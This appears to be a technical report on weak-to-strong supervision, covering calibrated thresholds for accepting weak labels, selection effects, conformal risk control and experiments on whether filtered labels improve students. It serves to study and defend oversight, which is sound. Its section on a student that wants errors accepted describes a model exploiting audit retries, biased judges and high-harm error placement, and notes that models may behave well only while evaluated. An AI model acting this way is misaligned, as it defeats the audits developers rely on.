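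Measuring how often the student agrees with itself can make this worse. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, points out that when a model's most frequent answer is wrong, more samples make it look more certain. For example, if a student choosing between two answers gives the wrong one 60% of the time, the wrong answer wins a majority of 11 samples 75% of the time and of 101 samples 98% of the time (own arithmetic).

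### Selection pressure is enough

Suppose half the tasks are too hard for the student, so it always gets them wrong, and it always gets the other half right. A wrong answer passes the supervisor's threshold 1% of the time and a right answer 30% of the time. With one answer per task, 3.2% of accepted answers are wrong, which is below a 5% target. Suppose instead that the student makes several independent tries at each task and submits the one with the highest trust score. All figures in the table are this report's own calculations.

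| Tries per task | Hard tasks with an accepted (wrong) answer | Easy tasks with an accepted (right) answer | All tasks accepted | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 30.0% | 15.5% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 83.2% | 44.0% | 5.6% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 99.9% | 59.1% | 15.4% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 100.0% | 81.7% | 38.8% |

The error rate rises even though the student isn't trying to deceive anyone and its individual answers are no worse than before. After 20 tries, nearly every easy task has an accepted answer, so almost all the answers that further tries add are wrong. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports the same pattern in model-written code checked by unit tests. Models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, and a program that passes the tests is more likely to be faulty on the harder tasks that remain.

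Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a closely related case, in which the system submits a random one of the answers that a checker accepts. If each try at a task is correct and accepted with probability $a$, and accepted at all with probability $s$, then after $N$ tries

$$P(\text{the submitted answer is correct}) = \frac{a}{s}\big(1-(1-s)^N\big)$$

The second factor is the chance that the checker accepts at least one answer, so an accepted answer to this task is correct with probability $a/s$, however many tries there are. More tries raise the overall error rate only because the checker then accepts answers to more of the tasks where $a/s$ is low.

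Some tasks are almost entirely beyond real models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from a 128-problem sample of the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. According to Iyengar, ten tries include a right answer for only 61% of the problems, because the model almost never solves 44 of them. If all the problems were equally hard, the figure would be 96%. Real tries are also less independent than in the example, and a student that keeps repeating one wrong answer gains less from extra tries.

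Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured the effect in a language model trained on its own solutions to mathematics problems, after an automatic verifier had approved them. They grouped problems by how many attempts it took to get at least one approved and one rejected solution, and asked human experts to recheck a sample of the approved solutions. The experts found 28% wrong for problems that took two attempts, 35% for those that took three or four, and 49% for those that took five to eight. Because the groups contain different problems, these differences reflect difficulty as well as selection, but selection lets the harder problems into the training data.

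Adding more judges may not help. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 were approved by at least six of eight language-model judges. Suppose each judge approves 97% of right answers, and approves a third of the wrong answers with probability 75% and the rest with probability 10%. One judge then approves 31.7% of wrong answers, while a very large panel voting by majority approves 33.3%. The panel also approves nearly all right answers, but that is a smaller proportional gain, so its approvals are slightly less reliable than a single judge's (own arithmetic). Iyengar proves that when there are many tries, comparing these proportional gains determines whether a panel does better than one judge. Real judges failed this test on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

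If the developer knows the number of tries, $N$, the joint error rate (the share of all tasks with an accepted wrong answer) still has a simple bound. The student can only submit an accepted wrong answer if at least one of its $N$ tries is wrong and passes. The chance of that is at most $N$ times the chance for a single try, however the student chooses among its tries (own derivation). In the example, the joint error rate is 0.5% with one try, so it can be at most 10% with 20, and it is actually 9.1%. A developer could therefore calibrate at $\alpha/N$. But holding the joint rate to 1% with 20 tries means calibrating at 0.05%, which requires at least 1,999 reference labels. The bound also doesn't cover changes that training makes to the student.

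Recalibrating on the answers the student actually submits restores validity with no such allowance. How many answers then pass depends on the trust score. With 20 tries, suppose a stricter threshold passes 0.1% of wrong answers and 3% of right ones. Then 4.2% of accepted answers are wrong, and the threshold accepts 24% of tasks, more than with a single try. But if the supervisor only marks answers as pass or fail, there is no stricter threshold, and a valid procedure with a 5% target would have to reject everything (own arithmetic).

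### Thresholds that change the data

Recalibration deals with outputs that already exist. A developer might instead want to fix a threshold now and know that it will still be safe after the student adapts to it. Researchers call it performativity when a rule changes the behavior it was based on. The usual example is a bank whose lending rule changes how applicants behave and therefore how often they default.

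Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, approach a workable threshold in small steps. The developer starts at a threshold with no loss, such as one that rejects every label. In each round they collect fresh checked examples produced under the current threshold $\lambda_{t-1}$, and move to the loosest $\lambda$ that satisfies

$$\hat R_n(\lambda_{t-1},\lambda) + c + \tau(\lambda_{t-1}-\lambda) \le \alpha$$

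The first term is the average loss the fresh examples would have at the new threshold. The second, $c$, allows for sampling error, with δ divided over all the rounds the procedure might need. The third allows for the losses changing in response to the new threshold, and $\tau$ must be at least the fastest rate at which they can respond. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss then stays at or below α in every round.

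Suppose trust scores run from 0 to 1, α is 5%, the sampling allowance is one percentage point and $\tau$ is 0.5. Even if the first sample contains no errors, the threshold can move only from 1 to 0.92. The developer must then let the student respond before checking a new sample. If δ is 10%, spread over ten rounds, a one-point allowance requires about 3,000 reference labels per round (own arithmetic, using the normal approximation).

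Li and colleagues tested the method on credit data with simulated applicants, who lowered their predicted risk by 0.3 whenever that was enough for approval. The final loss stayed within the target whenever $\tau$ was as large as the theorem requires. The method needs a loss that never increases as the threshold gets stricter, so for weak labels it suits the joint error rate. Choosing $\tau$ would be the hard part, since nobody has measured how quickly a student's accepted errors change with the threshold.

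Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, seek a coverage guarantee at the point where retraining no longer changes the predictor. They measure feedback by a sensitivity $L$, which limits how far the data distribution can move, in total variation distance, per unit of change in the predictor. If $L$ is 1 or more, no procedure can guarantee coverage at equilibrium in every such environment from finite data, unless it returns every possible answer. Below 1, a guarantee is possible up to a small excess error, but the data needed grow in proportion to $1/(1-L)^2$. Compared with a sensitivity of 0, that is 4 times as much data at 0.5, about 11 times at 0.7 and 100 times at 0.9.

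One of their constructions shows where the factor comes from. Suppose the predictor is a single number $\theta$ and the outcome occurs with probability $a + L\theta$. Retraining settles where the prediction equals this probability, at $\theta = a/(1-L)$. When the sensitivity $L$ is 0.7, an error of one percentage point in $a$ becomes 3.3 points at equilibrium. To offset this, the developer must estimate $a$ 3.3 times as precisely, which takes about 11 times as many examples.

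These limits apply to a guarantee about the equilibrium. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that if the deployed predictor is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of equilibrium, coverage at equilibrium falls short by at most $L\varepsilon$. The first step of the proof, ordinary calibration on data drawn after the predictor is fixed, doesn't involve $L$. A developer who only wants a bound for the current pool can stop at that step and avoid the $L\varepsilon$ shortfall (own observation).

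### Limiting how far the student moves

Training data can also change the student's output distribution. In feedback covariate shift, earlier observations determine which new examples a system proposes, as when a model trains on accepted answers and then gives different answers to the next questions. This shift is worse than an ordinary change in the mix of inputs because the new examples depend on the calibration data.

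With a language model, the developer has one useful piece of information, which is the probability of each output under both the old student and the new one. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use it to limit how far the new model can depart from an old one that is known to be safe. A policy here means the distribution of outputs for each input. They define a limited policy

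$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a\mid x) \ \propto\ \min\big\{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_{\text{safe}}(a\mid x)\big\}$$

which stays close to the safe policy when $\beta$ is small and approaches the new one as $\beta$ grows. The developer checks outputs from earlier policies and reweights them to estimate the loss at each $\beta$. Starting from the smallest value, they raise $\beta$ until the estimate, with an allowance for the next output, would exceed α. Simply taking the most ambitious candidate whose estimated loss looks acceptable would favour lucky estimates, as it does with thresholds.

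The average loss is then at most α plus a term for how much the chosen $\beta$ depends on any one calibration example. The theorem needs exact weights, which require too much computation, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them. In a test on artificial sequence-design problems, more than 80% of the new policy's proposals soon violated the constraint when the policy was unrestricted, while the method kept violations near the chosen level.

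For weak-to-strong training, the loss could be set to 1 when a wrong answer passes a fixed trust threshold. The developer would then need an earlier student whose accepted answers are known to be reliable enough. Such a student may exist for the first few rounds, but the approach also makes the student's behaviour change more slowly, and changing that behaviour is part of the purpose of training.

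Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, replace the bound on the average with one that holds with high probability in each round. They warn that learn-then-test, which assumes i.i.d. data, may fail under this kind of feedback. Their own guarantee holds only in the limit of many observations and requires every possible action to keep at least some fixed probability. That requirement is reasonable for a choice among a few treatments but not for long written answers (own observation). In their language-model test, they fixed the sequence of models in advance, so the models did not respond to the calibration data.

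### Guarantees over the long run

Another family of methods makes no assumption about how the student responds. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use one to limit how often an AI agent takes harmful actions when weaker models oversee it. After each action they observe the loss $\ell_t$, a number from 0 to 1, and adjust a setting that makes the system more cautious as it rises:

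$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

where $\eta$ is a fixed step size. Adding up the updates over $T$ actions gives

$$\text{average loss} = \alpha + \frac{\lambda_T-\lambda_0}{\eta T}$$

If a high enough setting prevents all losses, $\lambda$ can't rise much above it, so the last term shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. This holds for any sequence of events, including one an adversary picks. On a modified version of SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks, weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent that the experimenters had made adversarial, and the share of harmful actions came close to the target.

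Applied directly to weak labels, the method would require a reference label for every accepted label, which would remove the reason for using weak labels. A random check can replace the full one (own derivation). The developer checks each accepted label with probability $q$, decided after the label and its score are final, and counts each error found as a loss of $1/q$. The expected joint error rate is then at most α plus

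$$\frac{\lambda_{\text{safe}}-\lambda_0}{\eta T} + \frac{1}{qT}$$

where $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ is a threshold that rejects everything. For 10,000 labels, with a 5% chance of a check, a step size of 0.05 and a threshold that starts at 0, the excess is at most 0.4 percentage points, and the developer expects to buy no more than 500 checks.

A guarantee on the long-run average loss doesn't restrict when errors occur. Suppose the developer checks every accepted label, α is 5%, the step size is 0.05 and the threshold starts at 1. After 1,000 labels with no accepted errors, the threshold would be −1.5, and the procedure could then accept up to 53 wrong labels in a row before rejecting everything. The average loss would still be only about 5%. If the threshold couldn't fall below 0, the run would be at most 22 labels (own arithmetic).

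| Method | What it bounds | What the developer must know or assume |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh random audit | The error measure of the chosen procedure, for the audited pool | Outputs and scores final before the draw, and reliable checks |
| Li and colleagues | Expected loss in every round, with probability at least 1 − δ | A limit on how fast losses respond to the threshold, a threshold with no loss, and fresh checks in each round |
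| Mahrous and Di Pietro | Average coverage at equilibrium, up to a small excess error | An equilibrium, sensitivity below 1, and further conditions on retraining |
| Prinster and colleagues | Average loss of the next policy, up to a stability term | A safe policy, the probabilities of outputs, and a stable source of questions |
| Guo and colleagues | Loss in each round, with high probability in the limit | A finite list of candidates, a safe fallback, positive probability for every action, and policies that settle down |
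| Overman and Bayati | Average loss over the long run | The true loss after every action, and a setting cautious enough to prevent losses |

None of these works tests its method on weak-to-strong training. The theory gives sufficient conditions for a guarantee, but no experiments show how strongly a student's errors respond to a threshold on its supervisor's trust scores.

### Repeated rounds of labelling

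The student becomes the next supervisor when a developer trains a model on accepted labels, has it label more data, and repeats. Huang and colleagues tried something similar on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They took Colander, a method that retrains a small image classifier in each round and collects a few more human labels, and replaced its threshold step with their own procedure. With a 5% error target, 5.61% of the machine labels were wrong, compared with 3.45% under Colander's own threshold step, which adds a safety margin but has no guarantee. Their version labelled more of the data, 94.33% compared with 83.74%.

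They suggest two explanations for the excess. One is that the examples may no longer be i.i.d. after the first round. In the invented pool, 30% of all labels are wrong, and the first round removes 160 labels that are mostly correct. Of the remaining 840, 292 are wrong, or 35% (own arithmetic), so a calibration set that represented the original pool no longer represents what is left. The new supervisor also depends on the old calibration answers, because they set the threshold that selected its training data.

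The other explanation is that a bound on the false labelling rate in each round doesn't carry over to the rounds combined. Suppose round one accepts 100 labels, 10 of them wrong, in half of all runs and accepts none in the other half. Its false labelling rate, averaged over all runs, is 5%. Round two accepts labels the same way, but only in the runs where round one accepted none. Its rate is also 5%, yet 10% of the combined labels are wrong in every run (own arithmetic).

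High-probability bounds on the share of wrong labels combine more easily. If that share is at most 5% in each round, it is at most 5% across all the rounds together. But all the bounds have to hold at once, so the rounds must split δ between them, as separate thresholds for several subjects do. With a 5% target and a total δ of 10% split equally over ten rounds, each round needs at least 90 error-free checks. If the number of rounds isn't known in advance, round $t$ can use $\delta/(t(t+1))$, because these amounts never add up to more than δ. The tenth round then needs at least 137 error-free checks (own arithmetic).

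Each round therefore needs its own random audit of the new supervisor's labels, as well as its own share of δ. Without an audit, accepted errors can lead to more errors. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical work on AI systems that build on their own discoveries, describes how wrongly accepted items change what a system generates later, so that it keeps reproducing the same error. An audit against reference labels counts the student's learned mistakes when they reappear as labels, but it doesn't remove them from the student. The next section covers the separate question of whether a chain of students becomes more accurate from round to round.

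### A student that wants errors accepted

Suppose the student tries to get wrong labels into the training data. It knows the procedure, the target and the size of the audit, and it can choose the outputs and, through them, the trust scores. The developer fixes all of these before drawing the audit at random.

The bound still holds if the developer uses a test suited to random draws from a fixed pool, because the guarantee applies to every possible pool, including one designed to exploit the threshold (own derivation). Knowing the method doesn't help the student, provided it can't predict the draw or change its outputs afterwards.

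The student can still make the procedure useless. If it gives its wrong outputs the highest trust scores, a test that begins with the strictest threshold will stop immediately, and the developer will get no labels. The student can also exploit the failure probability, because learn-then-test can certify a threshold with probability up to δ even when the pool is unsafe at every threshold. If the developer requests a new pool after each failed audit, the student gets another chance, so each attempt needs its own share of δ, as each further round does.

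The guarantee does depend on the checkers who supply the reference labels. A student that learns which wrong answers the supervisor accepts may also learn which ones the checkers accept, especially if the checker is another model. Mouzouni found that a language-model judge asked once per answer approved between 38% and 94% of incorrect answers, depending on the test, and that asking it more often doesn't remove a systematic bias. If such a judge supplied the reference labels and never rejected a right answer, a measured error rate of 5% would mean a true rate of about 8% if the judge approved 38% of incorrect answers, and about 83% if it approved 94% (own arithmetic).

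This can happen without deliberate deception. In the hardest group of problems Rao and colleagues examined, human experts found 49% of approved solutions wrong, while two language-model judges found 24% and 13% wrong. The earlier correction for imperfect reference labels relies on knowing how many wrong labels the checker catches. If the student's outputs change, the developer has to measure that figure again on the new outputs, using checks the student can't influence.

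An audit also covers only the outputs in its pool. Current models sometimes seem to recognise when they are being evaluated, so good behaviour during audits is weak evidence of good behaviour after they stop. Auditing at random throughout deployment avoids a clear end point. If each output has a 5% chance of a reliable check, the chance that 50 wrong outputs all go undetected is only 8% (own arithmetic). A single wrong output has a 95% chance of going undetected, which matters if one is enough to do serious damage.

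### Permitted errors that do the most harm

A 5% limit on 160 accepted labels leaves room for 8 wrong ones. Because the bound gives every error the same weight, a strategic student could make its errors where they matter most. Eight wrong dates in history questions may hardly matter, while eight labels that approve insecure code might teach the next model to write it. Separate thresholds for each subject prevent the errors from all falling in one subject, but some errors within a subject are still worse than others.

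A developer can instead weight errors by severity. Let $v_i$, between 0 and 1, be the harm that label $i$ would do if it were accepted and wrong. Conformal risk control then applies to the loss

$$L_i(\lambda) = v_i\,\mathbf{1}\{S_i > \lambda \text{ and } E_i = 1\}$$

where $S_i$ is the trust score and $E_i$ is 1 if the label is wrong. This loss never increases as the threshold rises, so the original theorem covers it (own derivation). Experts need to judge severity only for the labels in the audit, by rules that the developer sets beforehand. Suppose a dangerous error has weight 1, a harmless one has weight 0.01, and the pool has 10,000 labels. A limit of 0.1% then allows on average 10 dangerous errors, or 1,000 harmless ones, or a mixture with the same total weight. It requires at least 999 reference labels (own arithmetic).

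Li and colleagues go further and bound the average of the worst 10% of losses. They tested this on credit data in which 6.4% of borrowers defaulted, with a simulated cost for each default. The test used 10,000 examples per round, compared with 2,000 for the ordinary average, because most borrowers caused no loss and so provided little information about the largest losses. For weak labels, this measure is useful only if some errors count more than others. When every error counts as 1, the average of the worst 10% is ten times the joint error rate, up to a maximum of 1 (own derivation).

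Rare errors are a problem for any weighting scheme. If one accepted label in 1,000 is dangerous, an audit of 380 accepted labels has a 68% chance of finding none. Even then, the audit would show only that the rate of dangerous errors is below about 0.6%, with 90% confidence (own arithmetic). When the question itself shows that a mistake would be dangerous, it may be better to check every label on such questions. Severity weights also add up the harm of individual errors, so they miss harm from combinations, such as several wrong labels that each look minor but together teach the student the same false rule.

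## Does a lower label error rate make a better student?

A lower label error rate often makes a better student, but the error rate alone is a poor guide. The guarantees in the earlier sections cover the accepted labels, not the model trained on them. In one set of chess experiments, two students learned from accepted labels with error rates of 5% and 7%. One scored four percentage points higher than a student trained on correct answers, and the other scored 13 points lower. The outcome also depends on how many labels the threshold keeps, which questions it removes, and whether the remaining errors form a pattern the student can learn.

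### Reading trust from the supervisor's hidden state

The chess results come from the neural trust functions of Uzunoğlu and colleagues. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each token its last layer produces a vector called the hidden state. A neural trust function is a small network that takes the weak supervisor's hidden state at the last token of the answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. The developer has the supervisor answer questions whose correct answers are known, marks each answer right or wrong, and trains the network to predict the marks.

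Most of the useful information appears only once the supervisor has answered. On chess puzzles, the network ranked labels with an AUC of 0.956 when it used the last token of the answer, but 0.744 when it used the last token of the question. The network also needs a fair amount of labelled data, as its AUC rose from 0.759 with 100 labelled puzzles to 0.842 with 1,000 and 0.956 with 50,000.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions about world knowledge, on mathematics and on chess. Within each comparison, every method kept the same number of labels, so differences between students reflect which labels they saw. Each method kept 50,000 labels for chess and at most 2,000 for each set of world-knowledge questions. Because the experiments fixed this number instead of using a certified threshold, their results come with no bound on the error rate. For world knowledge,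 each method kept as many labels as the supervisor got right, which a developer without an answer key wouldn't know.

The table gives the accuracy of six of the students. "Unfiltered" means weak labels for randomly chosen questions, except in the first mathematics row, where the questions were chosen partly by difficulty. "Correct labels" means the same number of examples with the true answers.

| Task and models | No training | Unfiltered | Filtered | Correct labels |
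|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge, Qwen3-0.6B supervises Qwen3-14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| World knowledge, OLMo2-1B supervises OLMo2-13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B supervises Qwen3-4B | 10.9% | 19.6% | 22.0% | 22.9% |
| MATH problems, Gemma3-1B supervises Llama-3.1-8B | 45.8% | 43.0% | 51.1% | 51.7% |
| Chess, Qwen3-0.6B supervises Qwen3-14B | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
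| Chess, OLMo2-1B supervises OLMo2-13B | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

Filtering helped in every row. The Llama student is the clearest case, because training on unfiltered labels made it worse than no training, while 500 filtered labels brought it close to the student trained on correct answers.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested eight model combinations on world knowledge. The student did not differ significantly from one trained on correct labels in five, was significantly better in one and was significantly worse in two. But they used a one-sided test and chose its direction after seeing which student had scored higher, which doubles the false-alarm rate from 5% to 10%. With a two-sided test, none of the eight differences is significant (own arithmetic). In chess, three of the four significant wins for filtering remain significant after this correction, as do all three significant losses.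 The test also doesn't account for variation between training runs, and there may still be differences too small to detect.

The students scored 0% on the chess puzzles before training because they often failed to write a valid move. The Qwen supervisor found the listed move in only 6.9% of puzzles, so about 93% of the unfiltered labels were wrong, but the 14-billion-parameter student still reached 38.1% after training on them. Cutting the label error rate to 5% added six points. Most of the score probably came from learning the answer format and from what the student already knew (own inference).

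The comparison with correct labels also leaves out the labelled examples used to train the trust function. A developer who has 50,000 labelled puzzles could train the student on them directly.

### What else the filter changes

A filter that removes wrong labels also changes which questions the student sees. Uzunoğlu and colleagues separated the two effects using chess puzzles, each of which has a difficulty rating. They compared five training sets for Qwen students of four sizes, given here in billions of parameters.

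| Training set | 1.7 | 4 | 8 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random puzzles, weak labels | 22.1% | 27.0% | 33.7% | 38.1% |
| Random puzzles matched to the filtered set's difficulty, weak labels | 24.8% | 29.7% | 32.7% | 35.9% |
| Filtered puzzles, weak labels | 25.4% | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.1% |
| Filtered puzzles, correct labels | 24.8% | 35.3% | 36.2% | 43.6% |
| Random puzzles, correct labels | 23.0% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 39.9% |

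The trust function favoured easy puzzles, so the filtered set might have helped because it was easier. The second row shows the results of training on a set matched to it in difficulty. This produced most of the gain for the smallest student and about a third of it for the next. It lowered accuracy for the two largest, so an easier training set can't explain why filtering helped them. Easier puzzles probably also have more correct labels (own observation), which makes the drop in accuracy stronger evidence against that explanation.

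The fourth row is the most direct test of whether a lower error rate helps. It uses the same filtered puzzles but replaces every weak label with the listed answer, which changes 4.73% of the labels. All four students did worse, by 0.1 to 1.8 points. One reason is that the puzzle collection lists only one best move per puzzle. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues checked the supposedly wrong moves with the chess engine Stockfish, it often rated them above the listed move. Some of the measured errors were therefore good labels, and an audit against such a list would reject thresholds that are safe.

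The last two rows both use only correct labels and differ only in the puzzles. The filtered puzzles were better for the smallest and largest students and slightly worse for the other two. For the largest student, the choice of puzzles made a difference of 3.7 points, nearly all of its lead over the student trained on random puzzles with correct answers. The relabelling results cover only Qwen students, so they don't show whether the OLMo student's 13-point shortfall came from its wrong labels or from the puzzles it wasn't trained on.

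### A chain of students

Uzunoğlu and colleagues also trained a chain of chess students, each supervising the next, larger one. The chain began with the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and ended with the 14-billion one, which reached 48.2%. The 14-billion model reached 44.1% when it learned directly from the smallest supervisor and 46.1% when it learned directly from an 8-billion one. A chain without filtering ended at 39.1%, only one point above its single-step version.

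So filtering made the chain more useful, at least on a task with a very large supply of labelled puzzles. A developer who wanted a guarantee would need a new audit in every round, for the reasons given in the previous section, and new labelled data whenever the trust function must be retrained for a new supervisor.

### A small test with guaranteed labels

Huang and colleagues tested whether labels chosen with a guarantee improve a model. They generated artificial data with ten classes, trained a classifier on 2,000 correctly labeled examples and used it to label 18,000 more. They used Conformal Labeling with a 10% target to choose which of these labels to accept. They then retrained the same kind of classifier on the original 2,000 examples plus the accepted ones, and tested it on 5,000 other examples.

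| Classifier | Labels accepted | Wrong among accepted | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 6,142 | 9.72% | 64.92% | 69.60% | 4.68 |
| Neural network | 5,715 | 8.85% | 65.68% | 68.28% | 2.60 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 4,006 | 9.56% | 59.80% | 60.06% | 0.26 |

The three error rates are within a percentage point of each other, but the largest gain is 18 times the smallest. XGBoost's gain is 13 more correct answers out of 5,000.

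Huang and colleagues don't report how the classifiers would have done with all 18,000 labels, so the experiment doesn't show that selection helped. They also don't compare the accepted labels with the 2,000 further correct labels they used for calibration. Training on those would have doubled the clean data and might have helped as much as the accepted labels did (own observation). Since each classifier learned from its own labels, no student was stronger than its supervisor.

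### Losing the hard questions

A weak supervisor is usually least sure of hard questions, so a strict threshold removes them first. In the mathematics experiment of Uzunoğlu and colleagues, the trust function for the smallest Qwen supervisor kept 71% of the problems at the easiest level and fewer than 2% of those at level five. Overall, 31% of the kept labels were wrong, but the error rate was 20% at the easiest level and 80% among the 51 kept problems at the two hardest levels (own arithmetic from the published breakdown).

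In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured how stricter label selection affects students. Their supervisor, for example Llama 3 8B Instruct, answered each mathematics question ten times. They used its most common answer as the label and the share of answers that matched it as the trust score. As they raised the trust score threshold, the labels became steadily more accurate, but the student improved at first and then got worse.

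Over the same range, the average difficulty of the remaining questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and the share of questions on counting and probability fell from 10.79% to 4.31%. Shi and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss of hard and varied questions. A stricter threshold also leaves fewer examples, which could explain part of the decline (own observation).

In the second stage of their remedy, the student trained on the filtered labels answers the discarded questions, again ten times each, and its consistent answers join the training set. A fresh copy of the strong model then trains on the expanded set.

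| Student and test | All weak labels | Filtered | Filtered, plus the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 75.20% | 80.28% | 81.50% |
| Llama 3 70B, MATH | 18.2% | 34.0% | 35.2% |
| DeepSeek 67B, GSM8K | 62.39% | 71.11% | 72.94% |
| DeepSeek 67B, MATH | 16.8% | 21.2% | 21.8% |

Filtering accounts for most of the improvement. Bringing back the discarded questions adds 0.6 to 1.8 points, and the gain on the 500-question MATH test is three to six questions. The scores are the best over several thresholds, so they are somewhat optimistic. Still, this second stage helped in all four cases. Its new labels come from the student, so a bound on the first set of labels doesn't cover them.

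### Scattered errors and systematic ones

Suppose two developers each accept 16,000 labels for yes-or-no questions, and 5% of the labels in each set are wrong. In the first set, the errors are scattered at random. In the second, the supervisor misunderstands one category of question, which makes up 5% of the set, and gets every label in it wrong. A simple student answers each new question by taking the majority label among the 11 most similar questions in its training set.

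With scattered errors, the student gets a question wrong only if at least six of the 11 labels are wrong, which happens about six times in a million. With systematic errors, all 11 neighbours of a question in the bad category are wrong, so the student gets the whole category wrong, which is 5% of all questions. If that category makes up a quarter of the questions in use, the student gets a quarter of them wrong. In an intermediate case, where 40% of the labels in a category are wrong at random, the student gets about 25% of that category wrong (own arithmetic).

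A large pretrained student knows more than this one, and may resist labels that contradict what it knows. But the same principle appears in the theory. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved one of the first bounds to explain how a student can correct its supervisor. (This is a different Lang from the one who substituted the student's own answers for some weak labels.) They call two examples neighbours if they are similar in some chosen sense, such as being paraphrases. Their condition is that any sizeable group of correctly labelled examples has neighbours among many of the wrongly labelled ones. If the group contains a share $u$ of the correct examples, its neighbours must include at least a share $cu$ of the wrong ones. For a student that nearly always treats neighbours alike,

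$$\text{true error} \;\le\; \text{disagreement with the weak labels} \;+\; a\Big(1-\tfrac{3}{2}c\Big)$$

where $a$ is the supervisor's error rate. When $c$ is above two thirds, the last term is negative, so the student can be wrong less often than it disagrees with its supervisor. To reproduce a wrong label, such a student would have to get the correctly labelled neighbours wrong too. If wrong labels sit together with no correct neighbours, $c$ is small and the student can copy them at no cost.

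They tried this on film reviews, with a supervisor that called a review positive if it contained "incredible" more often than "horrible", and negative if the reverse. For negative reviews, $c$ was about 0.85, and the supervisor was wrong on 11% and the student on 4%. For positive reviews, $c$ was about 0.50, and the supervisor was wrong on 33% and the student on 35%. The student also did much better than guessing on reviews that contained neither word, with error rates of 16% and 29%, although it had no labels for them. A student can therefore correctly answer some of the questions whose labels a threshold rejects, if those questions resemble accepted ones.

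Systematic errors are usually worse for the student than random errors at the same rate, but not always. In *From Theory to Decision Rule*, Xu, James and Ryu (2026) trained small image classifiers on labels from BiomedCLIP, a model that links biomedical images to text, and then on labels with random errors at the same rate. BiomedCLIP's errors were more harmful on tissue slides, where they lowered the student's AUC by 0.09 to 0.11, and on skin lesions, where they lowered it by 0.08 to 0.20. On chest X-rays they were less harmful than random errors, by 0.03 to 0.04. BiomedCLIP labelled the X-rays only as normal or abnormal, and even when a label was wrong about a particular disease, it carried information about others.

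Xu and colleagues also give a formula for the value of a label with random errors, as a fraction of a clean one. For yes-or-no questions with balanced answers, it is

$$1 + \eta\log_2\eta + (1-\eta)\log_2(1-\eta)$$

where $\eta$ is the error rate. By this formula, the invented pool of 1,000 labels, 30% of them wrong, is worth about 119 clean labels. The 160 accepted labels, 5% of them wrong, are worth about 114 (own arithmetic). If errors were purely random, filtering would gain this developer nothing, because the loss of 840 labels would cancel the improvement in accuracy. Filtering pays mainly when it removes errors that the student would otherwise learn.

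### What the student inherits

*Accuracy Is Not Value* works out the same distinction exactly for a simple kind of student. The student predicts a number from a fixed set of features, its predictions depend linearly on the labels, and it has unlimited weakly labelled data. The supervisor's error then splits into a part that the student's features can represent, $e_{\text{in}}$, and a part they can't, $e_{\text{out}}$. With squared errors,

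$$\text{supervisor's error} = \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2 + \|e_{\text{out}}\|^2 \qquad\quad \text{student's error} = A + \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2$$

where $A$ is the error the student would have with perfect labels. The student inherits the first part in full and filters out the second. It beats its supervisor when $\|e_{\text{out}}\|^2$ is larger than $A$.

In the main example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two imagined worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. These numbers fit a supervisor error with parts of size 4 and 1, and a student with $A = 2$ (own reconstruction). The student's error is then 2 + 1 = 3 if it filters out the large part, and 2 + 4 = 6 if it inherits only the large part.

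The most accurate supervisor may not be the best one for training the student. In simulations, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors pointed equally in all directions and 0.34 when they were structured. Unlabelled data isn't enough to choose the best weights for the supervisors. In one constructed example, two supervisors' labels fit two different truths equally well, but the best mixture gives the first supervisor a weight of 5/8 under one truth and 3/8 under the other. A modest number of reference labels is enough, because the expected loss from a poor choice of weights is roughly proportional to the number of supervisors minus one, divided by the number of reference labels.

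All the experiments are synthetic, and the theorems don't cover ordinary fine-tuning of a language model. The theorems also concern the choice between supervisors, whereas filtering one supervisor's labels changes which questions the student trains on as well as the errors in their labels. The formula above doesn't allow for that change in questions. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for high-dimensional linear regression, where the student copies the teacher's error in the directions the student learns and strongly dampens that error in the others.

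Two students with the same accepted labels can also differ in accuracy because one trained for longer. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analysed a small image network that learns from a simpler one. When data were plentiful, the student corrected wrong labels early in training, but further training could then make it worse. This matches the rise and fall in accuracy that Burns and colleagues saw in large students.

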